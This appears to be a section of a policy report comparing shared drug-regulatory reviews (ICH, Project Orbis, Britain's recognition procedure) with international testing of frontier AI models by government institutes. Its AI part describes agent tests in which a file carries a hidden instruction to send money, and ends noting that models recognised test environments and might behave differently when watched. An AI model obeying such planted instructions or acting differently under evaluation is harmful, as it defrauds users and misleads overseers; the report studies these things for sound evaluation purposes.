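An inspection gives a regulator the separate source of evidence that the five regulators in the earlier example needed. Inspections are best at finding false or unreliable records, as at GVK and Synapse. An inspection would probably have missed the fault in ROCKET AF, because the inspector would have found honest staff using the device exactly as instructed. Detecting that fault required a second measurement of the same blood, which existed only because researchers had wanted to study something else. Retained samples and occasional duplicate tests in another laboratory would give regulators a planned check of the same kind, at little cost compared with a trial of 14,000 people.

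Dependence on a few laboratories makes inspection efficient. One visit to Hyderabad called more than 1,000 products into question. If each country had required its own studies at local clinics, a single fraud would have affected fewer medicines, but regulators would have had many more clinics to inspect and would have visited most of them rarely or never. This efficiency depends on at least one regulator inspecting the laboratory. If all regulators assume that another agency has done so, they lose the one check that a common dossier cannot supply.

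Warnings also spread more easily when regulators rely on the same evidence. The French inspectors' report was immediately relevant to every European authority that had approved a product based on GVK's studies, and the EMA used it to make an EU-wide recommendation within eight months. In ROCKET AF, Bayer and Janssen had informed 26 authorities by 11 October 2015, less than three weeks after Alere confirmed that the recall applied. All of them could see which approval was in doubt because they knew the trial. Only the EMA and Japan's health ministry had sent written questions by that date, but the others could read the EMA's analysis a few months later.

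If each authority had required its own trial with a different instrument, comparing the results might have exposed the problem with the INRatio device years earlier, but nobody would have paid for several trials of that size. Doubts within the trial's own committee about the device took eight years to reach regulators, and GVK's staff falsified records for about five years before an inspector found out. In both cases, the shared evidence sped things up only once regulators knew of the problem.

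## What shared dossiers and joint reviews save, and what they replace

A company that wants to sell a medicine worldwide has to satisfy whichever regulator asks for the most, so it saves little when one country drops a test on its own. When regulators drop a requirement together under ICH, companies no longer have to run the study. This produces the savings, but it also gives the regulators the same blind spots.

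### Studies that companies no longer run

The savings are easiest to see in animal studies. Until 2009, ICH expected companies to test a single dose of a new drug for acute toxicity in animals before the first trial in people. This was historically the only test in drug development that used the animals' death as its endpoint, according to *Single dose acute toxicity studies* from the NC3Rs, a British body that works to reduce animal research. The NC3Rs pooled data with AstraZeneca and 17 other companies, and ICH removed the requirement in response.

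Other changes reduce the number of animals used without ending a test. Shortening long-term toxicity studies saves more than 80 rodents and more than 24 larger animals, usually dogs, for each medicine that needs such studies. When regulators tried out the new rule on rat cancer studies, all the agencies would have waived 12 of 45 studies. At 500 to 700 rats each, those 12 studies would use 6,000 to 8,400 rats.

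Good evidence supported some of these changes. Japan used to require a four-week rodent study before the first human trial, while Europe and the United States accepted two weeks. Japanese experts thought two weeks was too short to reveal damage to the testes. Toxicologists from Japan's health ministry and drug industry tested both lengths on 24 substances, which covered most known types of testicular poison. The two-week study detected the damage as well as the four-week one if the laboratory also examined sperm in detail, and ICH adopted it in 2000. Unlike the validation of the altered mice, which included only six human carcinogens, this test concentrated on the harms that the shorter study might miss.

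The reduction in trial participants is harder to measure, because trials that were never run leave no record. ICH's 1998 guideline on ethnic differences lets a regulator accept foreign trials together with a smaller "bridging" study in local patients, so a company need not repeat its whole programme in Japan. ROCKET AF had more than 14,000 patients. If Europe, the United States and Japan had each demanded a trial of that size, about 28,000 more people would have taken part to answer the same question. In practice the companies would probably have run smaller trials or skipped a market. Sharing one trial also leaves less evidence about rare harms.

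### How much sooner medicines arrive

Lau and Seifert (2025), in *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA*, compared the approval years of drugs that both agencies had approved, with at least one of the two approvals between 2013 and 2023. The EMA approved these drugs an average of 0.096 years, or about 35 days, later than the FDA. Because the study used only calendar years, a drug approved by the FDA in December and by the EMA the following January counts as a full year late, but these rounding errors should roughly cancel out over hundreds of drugs.

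The average still describes few medicines. Europe approved the middle half of the drugs in the same calendar year as the United States or the next, but the extremes ranged from 11 years earlier to nine years later. In the average, one drug that Europe approved 11 years earlier offsets 11 that it approved one year later. The average also leaves out 185 drugs that only the FDA had approved, some of which the EMA may have approved since.

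The gap is much larger for breast cancer drugs. Leo, Hentschel and colleagues (2020), in *FDA and EMA Approvals of New Breast Cancer Drugs*, compared 17 that both agencies approved between 1995 and 2018. The FDA approved 15 first, and the median gap was 363 days. Its reviews were shorter by a median of 269.5 days, which probably explains most of the gap. Twelve of the 17 had priority review at the FDA, while none had the EMA's equivalent. A common dossier can't remove a difference in review time, because that difference arises after both agencies have the file.

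Review times elsewhere have converged since companies began to use the CTD. In 2004 the FDA took about 400 days to approve a new drug and Health Canada more than 900, according to figures from the Centre for Innovation in Regulatory Science (CIRS), a London research group, reported by RAPS (2015). By 2022, the median at six major agencies lay between 322 and 430 days, according to Skerritt, Mayer and Francer (2025), in *Strengthening the Use of International Collaborative Regulatory Assessments and Regulatory Alignment*. Skerritt used to head Australia's regulator, and his two co-authors work for the drug company Eli Lilly.

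The CTD can have closed only part of the gap. ICH had agreed the format by 2000, so the gap of about 500 days in 2004 must have had other causes, and other reforms probably closed much of it. In the United States, companies pay fees in return for review deadlines, and in 2024 these fees covered 69% of the FDA's budget for regulating human drugs. Agencies have also created many faster routes for important medicines.

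Most of the remaining delay comes before the review starts. In 2022, companies applied to the EMA a median of 66 days after their first application anywhere, which was usually to the FDA. The median was 205 days for Canada, 229 for Australia and 270 for Switzerland, and the delays grew in 2023. A company can send the same Modules 2 to 5 everywhere on the same day, but it often chooses to apply later in smaller markets, or not at all. Companies tend to apply sooner when a drug offers more benefit or sells for a higher price.

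*Harmonizing health* (2025), a study by Sanofi and CIRS, tried to isolate the effect of ICH itself. It compared how long companies took to apply in ten markets, among them China, Brazil and Saudi Arabia, before and after each country became an ICH member or observer. It reports that membership shortened the delay. But countries usually join ICH while they are reforming their regulators in other ways. China joined in 2017, when it was also clearing a large backlog of applications and starting to accept more foreign trial data. Comparing a country with its own past can't separate these causes, though ICH membership plausibly helped.

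### Agreement before there is a dossier

Agencies also influence one another before a company applies. Since 2003, confidentiality arrangements have let the FDA, the EMA and the European Commission exchange unpublished information, including their unfinished assessments. Staff share this information in regular calls known as clusters, each on one field, such as cancer or children's medicines. An assessor worried about a side effect can ask a counterpart across the Atlantic whether the other agency has seen it too.

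A company can also ask both agencies for advice on a trial's design at the same time. It sends them the same plan and questions, on matters such as the comparison treatment, the main measure of benefit or the number of patients. The agencies discuss the plan privately and then meet the company together. Each gives its own advice, which may differ from the other's, and neither has to approve the drug later.

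Companies benefit because they can avoid running a trial that satisfies one agency but not the other. Patients can benefit too. The oseltamivir trials never defined pneumonia, and no later analysis could make up for that, so a second agency would have been most useful while the trials were being designed.

Joint advice can catch a mistake in a trial's design early, but it can also lead both agencies to accept the same weak design. If they agree in advance that tumour shrinkage is a good enough measure, the company has no reason to run a second trial that measures survival. Two years later, both agencies will probably find the results acceptable, and an outsider will count the two approvals as separate judgements.

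Skerritt and colleagues want agencies to share such advice more widely. They also want national advisory committees to meet earlier, partly because new issues raised late can lead to different labels in different countries. This is a nuisance for companies, but a late objection from people who had no part in the earlier discussions may be worth more than an early one. The FDA's advisers raised their objections to rimonabant after Europe had approved the drug.

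### Project Orbis

In May 2019 the FDA's cancer centre started Project Orbis, in which several agencies review the same cancer drug at about the same time. In *Project Orbis*, Pazdur, who then headed the centre, traces it to monthly calls that the agency's cancer staff had held with foreign regulators for 15 years. Australia and Canada joined the first review, and FDA's *Project Orbis* now also lists Brazil, Israel, Japan, Singapore, Switzerland and the United Kingdom as partners. The EMA has taken part only as an observer, a role it was due to begin in 2023 according to FDA's *International Regulatory Collaboration*.

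FDA's *Project Orbis Frequently Asked Questions* describes the procedure:

1. The FDA's reviewers or the company propose a drug. It should generally be promising enough to qualify for priority review.
2. The FDA asks its partners whether they want to take part, and the company authorises it to share information with each of them. The company chooses where to apply.
3. The agencies hold regular calls. The FDA shares its data analysis, and each agency shows the others its questions before it sends them to the company, or soon afterwards if they are urgent.
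4. Each agency completes its own review, negotiates its own label and decides on its own timetable.

The agencies can record their work in a common document called the Assessment Aid. *Meeting report*, an account of a panel discussion held in January 2022, explains that the company fills in some sections with data and summaries, and the regulators add their assessments in others. The company already makes its case in Module 2, but with the Assessment Aid it also shapes the document in which reviewers in several countries write their assessments.

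The first approval came on 17 September 2019, for a combination of lenvatinib and pembrolizumab against advanced cancer of the womb lining. The evidence was a trial of 94 patients, and the US, Australian and Canadian regulators finished three months before the FDA's target date, according to The Cancer Letter's *In a globe-spanning action, FDA and regulators in Australia, Canada jointly approve*. All three approvals were provisional and required more evidence. Canada's wording of who should receive the drugs differed slightly from the others'.

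The FDA had approved 101 cancer medicines through Orbis by September 2024, and at least one partner had also approved 88 of them. Two-thirds were new uses of existing drugs. Skerritt and colleagues compare the Orbis medicines with other cancer medicines at each partner agency:

| Partner | Delay before the company applied | Length of the review |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | 395 days shorter | 23 days longer |
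| Switzerland | 233 days shorter | 120 days shorter |
| Canada | 165 days shorter | 77 days shorter |
| Brazil | 90 days shorter | 50 days longer |
| Israel | 75 days shorter | 2 days longer |
| Singapore | 39 days shorter | 94 days shorter |

These figures probably overstate the programme's effect. Orbis takes only the most promising drugs, which companies would have wanted to sell quickly anyway and agencies would often have reviewed faster. Still, a drop of more than a year in Australia is too large to be explained by the choice of drugs alone.

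The timing of the agencies' reviews varies. In a Type A review, companies apply to the FDA and its partners at roughly the same time. In Type B, the partner receives the application more than 30 days later, and in Type C, usually after the FDA has approved the drug. Type C is the most common. Its partners don't attend the joint meetings, and Skerritt and colleagues describe it as information-sharing rather than collaborative review. A Type C partner starts with the FDA's finished analysis, so its reviewers may find it harder to form their own view.

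### Whether the partners still disagree

The Swiss regulator has published the most useful evidence on this. *Effect of Project Orbis participation by the Swiss regulator on submission gaps* (Zosso-Pavic, Li and colleagues, 2024) covers cancer applications that companies made in Switzerland in 2020 and 2021.

| | Through Orbis | Outside Orbis |
|---|---|---|
| Median delay after the application to the FDA | 33 days | 168 days |
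| Median Swiss review time | 235.5 days | 314 days |
| Swissmedic approved | 20 of 26 (77%) | 31 of 41 (76%) |
| Swissmedic and the FDA decided alike | 21 of 26 (81%) | 31 of 41 (76%) |

The study by Zosso-Pavic and colleagues covers too few drugs to show that Orbis made the agencies agree more often, though they conclude that it did and Swissmedic's *Project Orbis* (2024) repeats this. If Swissmedic had departed from the FDA on one more Orbis drug, agreement would have been 77%, almost the same as outside the programme. The study better supports the conclusion that Swissmedic reached a different decision from the FDA on about one Orbis drug in five. Most disagreements, both inside and outside the programme, were about new uses of existing drugs.

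Orbis therefore still allows regulators to reach their own decisions, at least in Switzerland. The Australian regulator stayed closer to the FDA's interpretation in Kim and colleagues' sample of approved drugs.

If several partners work from the FDA's calculations, their analyses are less independent, and a mistake in those calculations can reach every review at once. But the FDA's statisticians routinely rework patient-level data, which many of the partners might not do alone, so for those partners the shared analysis is probably better than the one it replaces. The FDA also sees its partners' questions, and a foreign reviewer may notice something that FDA staff missed. Counting such cases would show whether joint review adds scrutiny or only saves time.

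Simultaneous review also removes a benefit of delay. Later applications to the EMA often contained fuller data, and a regulator that decides several months after the FDA can read the first reports from American patients. Under Orbis, each partner decides earlier and on less mature data. This is a reasonable trade-off when a patient's cancer has no other treatment, but a worse one when the drug adds little to existing treatments.

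### When one agency reads for another

Orbis partners still carry out their own reviews. Other arrangements replace more of the work:

| Arrangement | Who examines the studies | What the other agencies do |
|---|---|---|
| Work-sharing | Different agencies take different modules | Comment on the report, then decide |
| Reliance | A reference agency | Give its assessment significant weight, then decide |
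| Recognition | A reference agency | Accept its decision |

Australia, Canada, Singapore, Switzerland and the United Kingdom share work through the Access Consortium. One agency typically reviews each of Modules 3 to 5 of the dossier, and the others check its report and agree a single list of questions. By the end of 2023 they had approved 60 new medicines this way. Companies applied to four of these agencies between 257 and 374 days sooner than they did for other drugs, but the reviews were only five days shorter in Canada and 27 in Australia.

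In 2021 the World Health Organization (WHO) published its good reliance practices for regulators of any size. An agency can rely on another for all or part of an assessment, for an inspection, or for safety monitoring after approval. The relying agency should check that the product is the same one the other agency reviewed, and it remains responsible for its own decision. It may do an abridged review, which concentrates on local requirements, or a shorter verification, which mainly confirms that the product matches the approved one.

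WHO also keeps a list of authorities that others can rely on. Its earlier category of "stringent" regulators consisted mainly of those that belonged to ICH, or had close ties to it, before the reform of October 2015. Since 2022 WHO has instead listed agencies based on evaluations of their performance. The regulators of Switzerland, South Korea and Singapore were the first to pass, in 2023, and the FDA and the European network followed in 2024.

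Many relying agencies depend on the EMA because they have trouble getting unredacted reports from the FDA and translated reports from Japan, according to Skerritt and colleagues. Relying on the EMA has a drawback, because European assessors usually lack the data to redo a company's analysis. An agency that relied on the EMA's assessment of oseltamivir, rather than the FDA's, would have inherited the claim about complications.

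### Britain's recognition procedure

The United Kingdom left the EU's medicines system after Brexit, and since January 2024 its regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), has run International Recognition Procedure. PDA's *Understanding the UK’s International Recognition Procedure* lists the accepted reference regulators: Australia, Canada, Japan, Singapore, Switzerland, the United States and the European authorities, including national ones. (PDA is a professional association for drug manufacturing.)

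MHRA's *International Recognition Procedure* sets out two routes for applications. Route A allows 60 days, with no pause while the company answers questions. If the MHRA finds a major objection that the company can't resolve in that time, the application may move to Route B, which takes up to 110 days. Orphan drugs, cell therapies, the first drugs of their class and medicines with a conditional approval elsewhere go straight to Route B. This gives the MHRA more time to review the medicines on which a reference agency is most likely to be wrong.

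*A Review of the UK's International Recognition Procedure*, by Wang, Zhang and Uddin, counted 456 decisions by 1 May 2025. Only 25 concerned new active substances, 11 on Route A and 14 on Route B. Eleven of the Route B decisions relied on the EMA, two on the FDA and one on Health Canada. The average Route B review of a new substance took 184 days, well beyond the target, perhaps because the figure includes the time companies spent answering questions. The three medicines that relied on American and Canadian approvals reached Britain before the European Commission had authorised them. The other 11 reached Britain later than the EU.

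By September 2026 the procedure was running on schedule, with a median of 60 days for Route A and 109 for Route B, almost exactly the limits (MHRA, 2026). But the median for new active substances on the ordinary national route was 86 days, so a full British review was faster than Route B. That month may have been unusual. The MHRA approved 39 new medicines in the year to March 2026, so a monthly median rests on very few cases. Still, the figures suggest that recognition now does more to reduce the agency's work than to shorten patients' wait.

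The MHRA seems aware that it could lose its reviewing skills. Citeline's *UK MHRA* reports that the agency wants to assess at least half of new innovative medicines itself and rely on recognition of other regulators' decisions for the rest.

Most recognition cases don't involve new substances, and many are probably generics. A survey by the generics industry's trade body found that companies with an EU approval got a British decision in under three months in 85% of cases, according to Pharmacy Business. Generics are also the medicines most exposed to faults at contract laboratories. Britain may be recognising an approval that rests on one EU country's assessment, and neither step would reveal invented data.

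Recognition can also pass on corrections. A company that uses it must tell the MHRA if reference regulators reach different decisions, according to Citeline's *UK's New International Recognition Procedure A 'Win-Win' For Stakeholders*. That would help in a case like lecanemab, where regulators disagreed openly, but not with a fault they had all missed.

### What a small agency gains and gives up

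Many countries, unlike Britain, don't have the capacity to review every new medicine themselves. WHO scores regulators against more than 250 indicators and rates the regulators of only eight of Africa's 54 countries as stable and well-functioning, according to Umaru, Adeyemi and colleagues (2026), in *Global Pharmaceutical Regulation*. An agency with a few pharmacists can't work through a dossier of several hundred thousand pages. If it insists on trying, patients may wait years for a poor review.

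To adapt the earlier example of five regulators to this choice, suppose a large agency misses 20% of serious defects, a small one working alone misses 60%, and 5% are undetectable to both because the dossier does not reveal them.

| | Defects the small agency misses | Defects both agencies miss |
|---|---|---|
| The small agency reviews for itself | 60% | 13.7% |
| The small agency relies on the large one | 20% | 20% |

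Reliance cuts the defects that reach the small country's patients from 60% to 20%. For the world as a whole it is a loss, because the weak review would still have caught some defects that the large agency missed. The small country would do best if it reviewed the drug itself, heard at once whatever the large agency found, and both acted on each other's warnings, but this is the most expensive option.

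The small agency could make up for the lost review by moving the freed staff to safety monitoring. They would need to find about a third of the defects that the large agency had missed to bring the joint figure back to 13.7%. This may be achievable, because reports from local patients and tests of medicines on sale can reveal problems that a second reading of the dossier could not. However, some patients will already have taken the drug. The plan also works only if the agency moves the staff, and a finance ministry may instead see reliance as a reason to employ fewer of them.

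The strongest objection to reliance is that it can mislead people about how thoroughly a medicine has been checked. If 28 of the 30 agencies that approved a medicine relied on the EMA, it has had no more close reviews than a medicine approved by two agencies, even though it looks safer. Agencies could prevent this misunderstanding by publishing, with each approval, whose assessment they used and which parts they checked themselves.

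A country can also require two reference approvals instead of one, as New Zealand plans to do for its recognition route. Skerritt and colleagues rightly object that this will slow approvals, because patients will have to wait for the slower agency, which usually took about a year longer for breast cancer drugs. But with the same invented numbers, a second full review by a large agency cuts the share of missed defects from 20% to 7.4%, at almost no cost to the country that relies on it. The second review seems worth the wait for a drug that is much like existing ones, but often won't be for a new treatment for a fatal disease, so a small agency could reasonably set a different rule for each.

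## Common tests and company-written reports in frontier AI evaluation

A government that wants to know what an advanced AI model can do has much the same choice as a small drug agency. It can test the model itself, which takes time and rare skills, or rely on what others have found. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, such as those behind ChatGPT. In most countries, developers can release them without approval. Several kinds of organisation still test them, and since 2024 the governments that do so have shared software, agreed on common methods and divided up some of the work.

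### Who tests a new model

Developers do most of the testing of frontier AI models. An AI evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Developers run many of them before release, for example to check whether a model could help someone attack a computer network or make a biological weapon. They publish the results in a system card, their own account of the model's tests and risks. In *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (2024), Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, most of them at the American research institute RAND, describe how Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI tie their precautions to test scores. (GPAI stands for general-purpose AI.) The companies' own rules require stronger safeguards for a model that crosses a threshold.

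In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests some models before release. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). CAISI had already run more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* adds that developers supply versions with reduced safeguards. Evaluators need these versions because, if a model refuses every question about explosives, they learn little about what it could explain to someone who got past the refusals.

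Developers take part voluntarily. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* describes the five companies as every major American frontier developer, but that list omits Meta.

Private and non-profit evaluators also test models, usually at a developer's invitation. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, presents their work as a complement to the developer's own, and says the right mix depends on factors such as how close a model is to a dangerous threshold and how much in-house expertise the developer has. It lists extra capacity during the busiest periods of testing as one service they can provide. An evaluator hired for that purpose is in a similar position to a CRO working for a drug company.

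Some American state laws and a voluntary White House accord now also call for outside auditors. An auditor normally checks whether a company did what it said it would do, rather than measuring the model.

### From safety to measurement

Governments agreed to cooperate on AI safety science at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. That November, ten members launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each takes part through its AI safety institute or a similar office. The network's mission statement (2024) gave these bodies the job of helping governments understand the risks of advanced AI and suggesting ways to reduce harm.

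In December 2025 the network's members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the change to the pace of AI development and linked the network's work to public trust and the adoption of AI. The new name describes a narrower job. Governments that disagree about how to regulate AI can still agree on how to measure a model, so the change may have helped to keep the network together. The narrower job also leaves each member to decide alone how much risk to accept.

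The first written agreement came in February 2026. *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), lists eight points on which members agree. Evaluators should state what a test is for before they run it, match the test conditions to that purpose, and consider how a model performs in different languages. They should check their results, for instance by reading transcripts of what the model did, and estimate the uncertainty of each evaluation. They should also report each evaluation separately, explain the main findings in plain language, and publish enough detail for others to repeat the test.

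The eight points in the network's statement cover only how to run and report a test, and none sets a pass mark. ICH's guideline on drug safety does give numbers, such as 1,500 people treated in total.

More detailed guidance followed in July 2026, when the members met in Seoul. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) addresses outside evaluators who run automated tests, in which software or another AI model grades the answers. It leaves a great deal out:

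- attempts to break a model's safeguards
- tests of AI agents, which use tools and carry out tasks in many steps
- tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way
- expert judgement of a model's work
- human uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people do something compared with, say, an internet search
- the interpretation of results

The network's members started with the tests that are easiest to standardise. They admit that automation can push evaluators towards whatever a machine can score, so the guidance advises comparing automatic grades with human ones on a sample. But some of the harms that governments fear most fall in the excluded areas. A chemistry quiz is a poor substitute for an uplift study in testing whether a model would help an amateur make a weapon. The network plans to cover agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice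 and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

The guidance builds mainly on NIST AI 800-2, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that was open for public comment until 31 March 2026. In February, NIST (2026) had already observed that the network's consensus reflected much of the work of CAISI, which is part of NIST, and promised that CAISI would keep advocating American interests in the discussions. At ICH, a joint group of regulators and companies writes the first draft of a guideline. For this guidance, a single government did much of the drafting, and industry took part in the workshops. This probably protects better against companies writing their own rules, but it gives one country's practices an early advantage everywhere.

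### One maths test, three scores

The network's first joint exercise is the best evidence of how far results can differ between institutes that run the same test. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes it. In October and November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta had released for anyone to download. They used three public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with agreed answers:

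- GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths problems
- SQuAD 2.0, a reading test that includes questions the text does not answer, to see whether the model invents something
- MMMLU, a test of knowledge in fourteen languages, which only the American institute ran

The technical staff met every week and wrote down their choices. All three institutes gave the model eight worked examples before each maths problem and asked it to reason step by step. The American and Singaporean institutes used the same eight examples.

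| Institute | Maths: exact answers | Reading: F1 score | How the institute prompted the reading test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9% at first, 96.2% after debugging | 77.5 | Four examples, basic instructions |
| United Kingdom | 94.8% | 73.3 | No examples, basic instructions |
| United States | 96.4% | 82.7 | No examples, step-by-step reasoning, detailed instructions |

(The F1 score combines how many of a model's answers are right with how many of the right answers it finds.)

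In maths, the first results were up to 6.5 percentage points apart. The institutes exchanged code and output logs, read the transcripts together and traced the gap to how the software picked the final answer out of the model's text and to the limit on how much text the model could produce. After the correction, the gap shrank to 1.6 points.

Singapore's first result implied that the model got 10.1% of the problems wrong, but the corrected figure was 3.8%, so the fault had made the error rate look more than two and a half times as high. The British and American institutes stated margins of error of about half a point, but these margins allow for chance in the sample, not for a program that misreads an answer.

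The institutes found the fault because they had set up the same test separately and then compared results. If all three had run Singapore's original program, they would probably all have reported about 90% and taken the match as confirmation. The FDA and the EMA also published different results for the same cell and gene therapy trials, but in the institutes' case somebody asked why the numbers differed and could find out in days.

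The 9.4-point gap in reading came from a choice rather than a fault, because the American institute had spent time improving its prompts and the other two had not. Evaluators call this elicitation, the work of getting a model to perform at its best. The British score may be closer to what a casual user would get, but the American score is more useful when the ability is dangerous, since a determined criminal will also spend time on the prompts. Under the network's 2026 guidance, evaluators should always grade answers in the same way, but how strictly they should standardise the prompts depends on what they want to learn.

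The exercise was openly a rehearsal. Its designers thought GSM8K and SQuAD 2.0 were probably too easy to distinguish between good models. They also didn't need Meta's cooperation, because anyone could download Llama. The exercise therefore could not show what happens when an institute has a few weeks with a model that only the developer can provide.

### Sharing out the work

In the later exercises, the members divided more of the work among themselves and duplicated less of it. The second exercise, in early 2025, examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led it, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

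The third exercise, on AI agents, was the largest so far, with nine participants (the United States was not among them). *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes its two strands. Singapore ran the first, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, for all the participants. It used Moonshot, one of the two testing platforms from the pilot, and gave two models 156 tasks in each of nine languages. In some tasks the user asked for something harmful, such as another person's chat history. In others the request was innocent, but a file the agent had to open contained a hidden instruction to send money to a stranger. The other institutes translated the tasks and tools, and their staff judged whether the agent had behaved safely in their own languages. On average, one model behaved safely in about 46% of tasks and the other in about 23%.

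In UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, two further AI models graded the same behaviour. Their grades differed from the human graders' in about 23% and 28% of cases, and in most languages they were more lenient. Automatic graders are attractive to an institute with few staff. But a grader that is too lenient for one institute will be too lenient for every institute that adopts it, just as the blood-testing device read too low at all 1,178 sites of ROCKET AF. The human graders were the safeguard here, though they sometimes disagreed among themselves, for example about whether sending a patient's personal data to a doctor without removing the name is harmful.

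In the second strand, the United Kingdom, the EU's AI Office and Australia tested two other models on hacking exercises from two public benchmarks, Cybench (40 tasks) and Intercode (79). They used Inspect, the British institute's open-source testing software. Inspect puts tests, models and tools into a standard form, so a test written in London can run in Brussels or Canberra without much new programming. It also includes many public benchmarks. CAISI wrote the version of Cybench they used, so the testing relied partly on American code, although the United States did not formally take part.

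The three institutes began with identical settings and gave the models ten attempts at each task. Each institute then changed something different, such as the instructions or how long a model could work. They learned more this way than if all three had repeated the same runs, but they were less likely to catch a mistake in the shared set-up. The set-up did have errors, such as missing files in the simulated computers, and the models ran into them in 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. Those tasks could still be solved in other ways, but the errors may have lowered the scores.

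Scores varied between attempts even when nothing had changed. On Intercode, one model solved 45 of the 79 tasks on some attempts but not on others, and the other model did so on 39. Two evaluators who each tried every task once could therefore get noticeably different lists of what the same model can do. The uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off, so a few repeat attempts per task would reduce the problem.

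Second, the choice of benchmark affected the scores more than any setting did. Both models did far worse on Cybench than on Intercode, while changing the instructions or removing a single tool made no significant difference. If that holds for other models, agreeing on settings is the easier part of harmonisation, and the important decision is which tests to run.

Seah and colleagues found that Model E got worse as the testers raised its temperature (a setting that makes a model's output more random), while Model F hardly changed. The British institute's web summary of the same exercise reports the reverse. One of the two is presumably a slip. The mistake matters little here, but if it is in the summary, an evaluator who read only that would adjust the wrong model, just as a drug reviewer who reads no further than Module 2 inherits any errors made between the data and the overview.

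### The European model report

When Paskov and colleagues surveyed the field in 2024, the European Union was the only member with a general legal power over these models. Its AI Act requires developers to evaluate general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm. A voluntary Code of Practice turns that duty into practical steps and gives developers who sign it a recognised way to show that they comply. One step is to give the EU's AI Office a model report describing the developer's tests and the risks it found.

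The Code has requirements for the tests behind such a report as well. According to the network's guidance, an appendix to its chapter on safety and security says that evaluations must demonstrate three qualities:

- Internal validity, which means that the result reflects the model and not a mistake in the test. Singapore's first maths score lacked it.
- External validity, which means that the result also holds outside the test.
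- Reproducibility, which means that someone else with the same materials gets the same result.

Paskov and colleagues had proposed these three qualities in a working paper written partly for the people drafting the Code. They also proposed a fourth, portability, so that institutions can easily run one another's tests. They wanted a standing taskforce of independent researchers to keep the standards up to date, because fixed rules could do more harm than good in such a young field.

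The AI Office can check a developer's claims by evaluating the model itself or appointing independent experts to do so. It can also demand information, ask for safety measures, remove a model from the market and, in extreme cases, impose fines. But the Act does not require developers to get permission before release, so the Office's powers look more like a drug agency's power to suspend a medicine than its power to approve one.

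AI has no equivalent of the CTD yet. Developers structure their system cards as they prefer, and the European model report goes to one authority. The network's members agree that report templates help others repeat a test, but in February 2026 they had not agreed on how flexible a template should be. The European report could become the common one by default if developers find it convenient to send the same text to other governments. Drug companies began to file one dossier everywhere for much the same reason.

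### How AI evaluation compares with drug review

Several writers on AI governance take drug regulation as a model. Salvador's report *Certified Safe* (2024) opens with Elixir Sulfanilamide, a liquid medicine that killed more than 100 Americans in 1937. Its maker had checked its flavour, appearance and smell but not whether it was poisonous. In 1938 Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. Salvador compares AI in 2024 with medicines before that law, because developers decided what testing, if any, to do before release.

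Salvador's proposed remedy follows aircraft certification more closely than the FDA's process. A regulator would first authorise the training of a very large model. The regulator and the developer would then write the requirements for the model, and the developer would plan and run an experiment for each one. The regulator would check the results before allowing release. As in drug review, the company would produce the evidence. Salvador also cites *Safe Before Sale*, a 2023 paper by Stein and Dunlop for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. The paper draws lessons for AI from the FDA.

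Others draw less on medicine regulation. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests that regulators could eventually use independent tests to decide on release. He names pharmaceuticals among the comparable industries but bases his proposal mainly on nuclear energy. Paskov and colleagues mention European chemicals law and international standards for medical devices. The comparison below, which uses the four layers of independence, is this report's own.

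| Layer | Drug review | Frontier AI evaluation in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Almost all from the company's studies | The developer's tests, plus tests that government institutes run on the model |
| Test standards | Detailed ICH guidelines that regulators put into effect | Voluntary guidance on automated tests, plus the EU's quality requirements |
| Analysis | The FDA and the PMDA redo the company's calculations; many others rely on summaries | Institutes analyse their own runs, sometimes with shared software |
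| Verdict | Each authority decides whether to allow sale | The developer decides; the EU can intervene |

The main strength of AI evaluation is that evaluators can easily produce new evidence. A drug agency almost never runs its own trial of a medicine, because a trial takes years and thousands of volunteers. An AI institute can test a model on its own questions in an afternoon, asking each one ten times. In the earlier example of five regulators, only new evidence could reduce the share of defects that no regulator could find from the dossier. AI evaluators can produce such evidence for little more than the cost of computing and staff time.

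But the developer decides when an institute gets a model, which version it gets and for how long. The pilot found that a score can change with apparently minor differences, including the exact version of a model and how far it has been compressed to use less computing power. Results from an early copy may therefore not apply to the product that people later use. After release, an institute can test the public version without permission, as a drug inspector can buy tablets from a pharmacy, but only with its safeguards on.

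The tests also measure performance on set tasks. That performance is about as loosely related to real-world harm as tumour shrinkage is to survival, and fewer people have studied the link.

In at least seven English-language runs of the third joint exercise, the agents' output indicated that they had recognised the environment as a simulation. One model created a fake identity on request and added that people should use such simulations responsibly. If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, all institutes that use similar simulated environments will be misled in the same way. This problem has no real counterpart in drug testing, because a tablet has the same chemistry inside a trial as outside it, although patients can guess what they are taking, as some may have done in the lecanemab trial. Seah and colleagues recommend more realistic tasks and tools, which would help with this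 problem and reduce technical failures.

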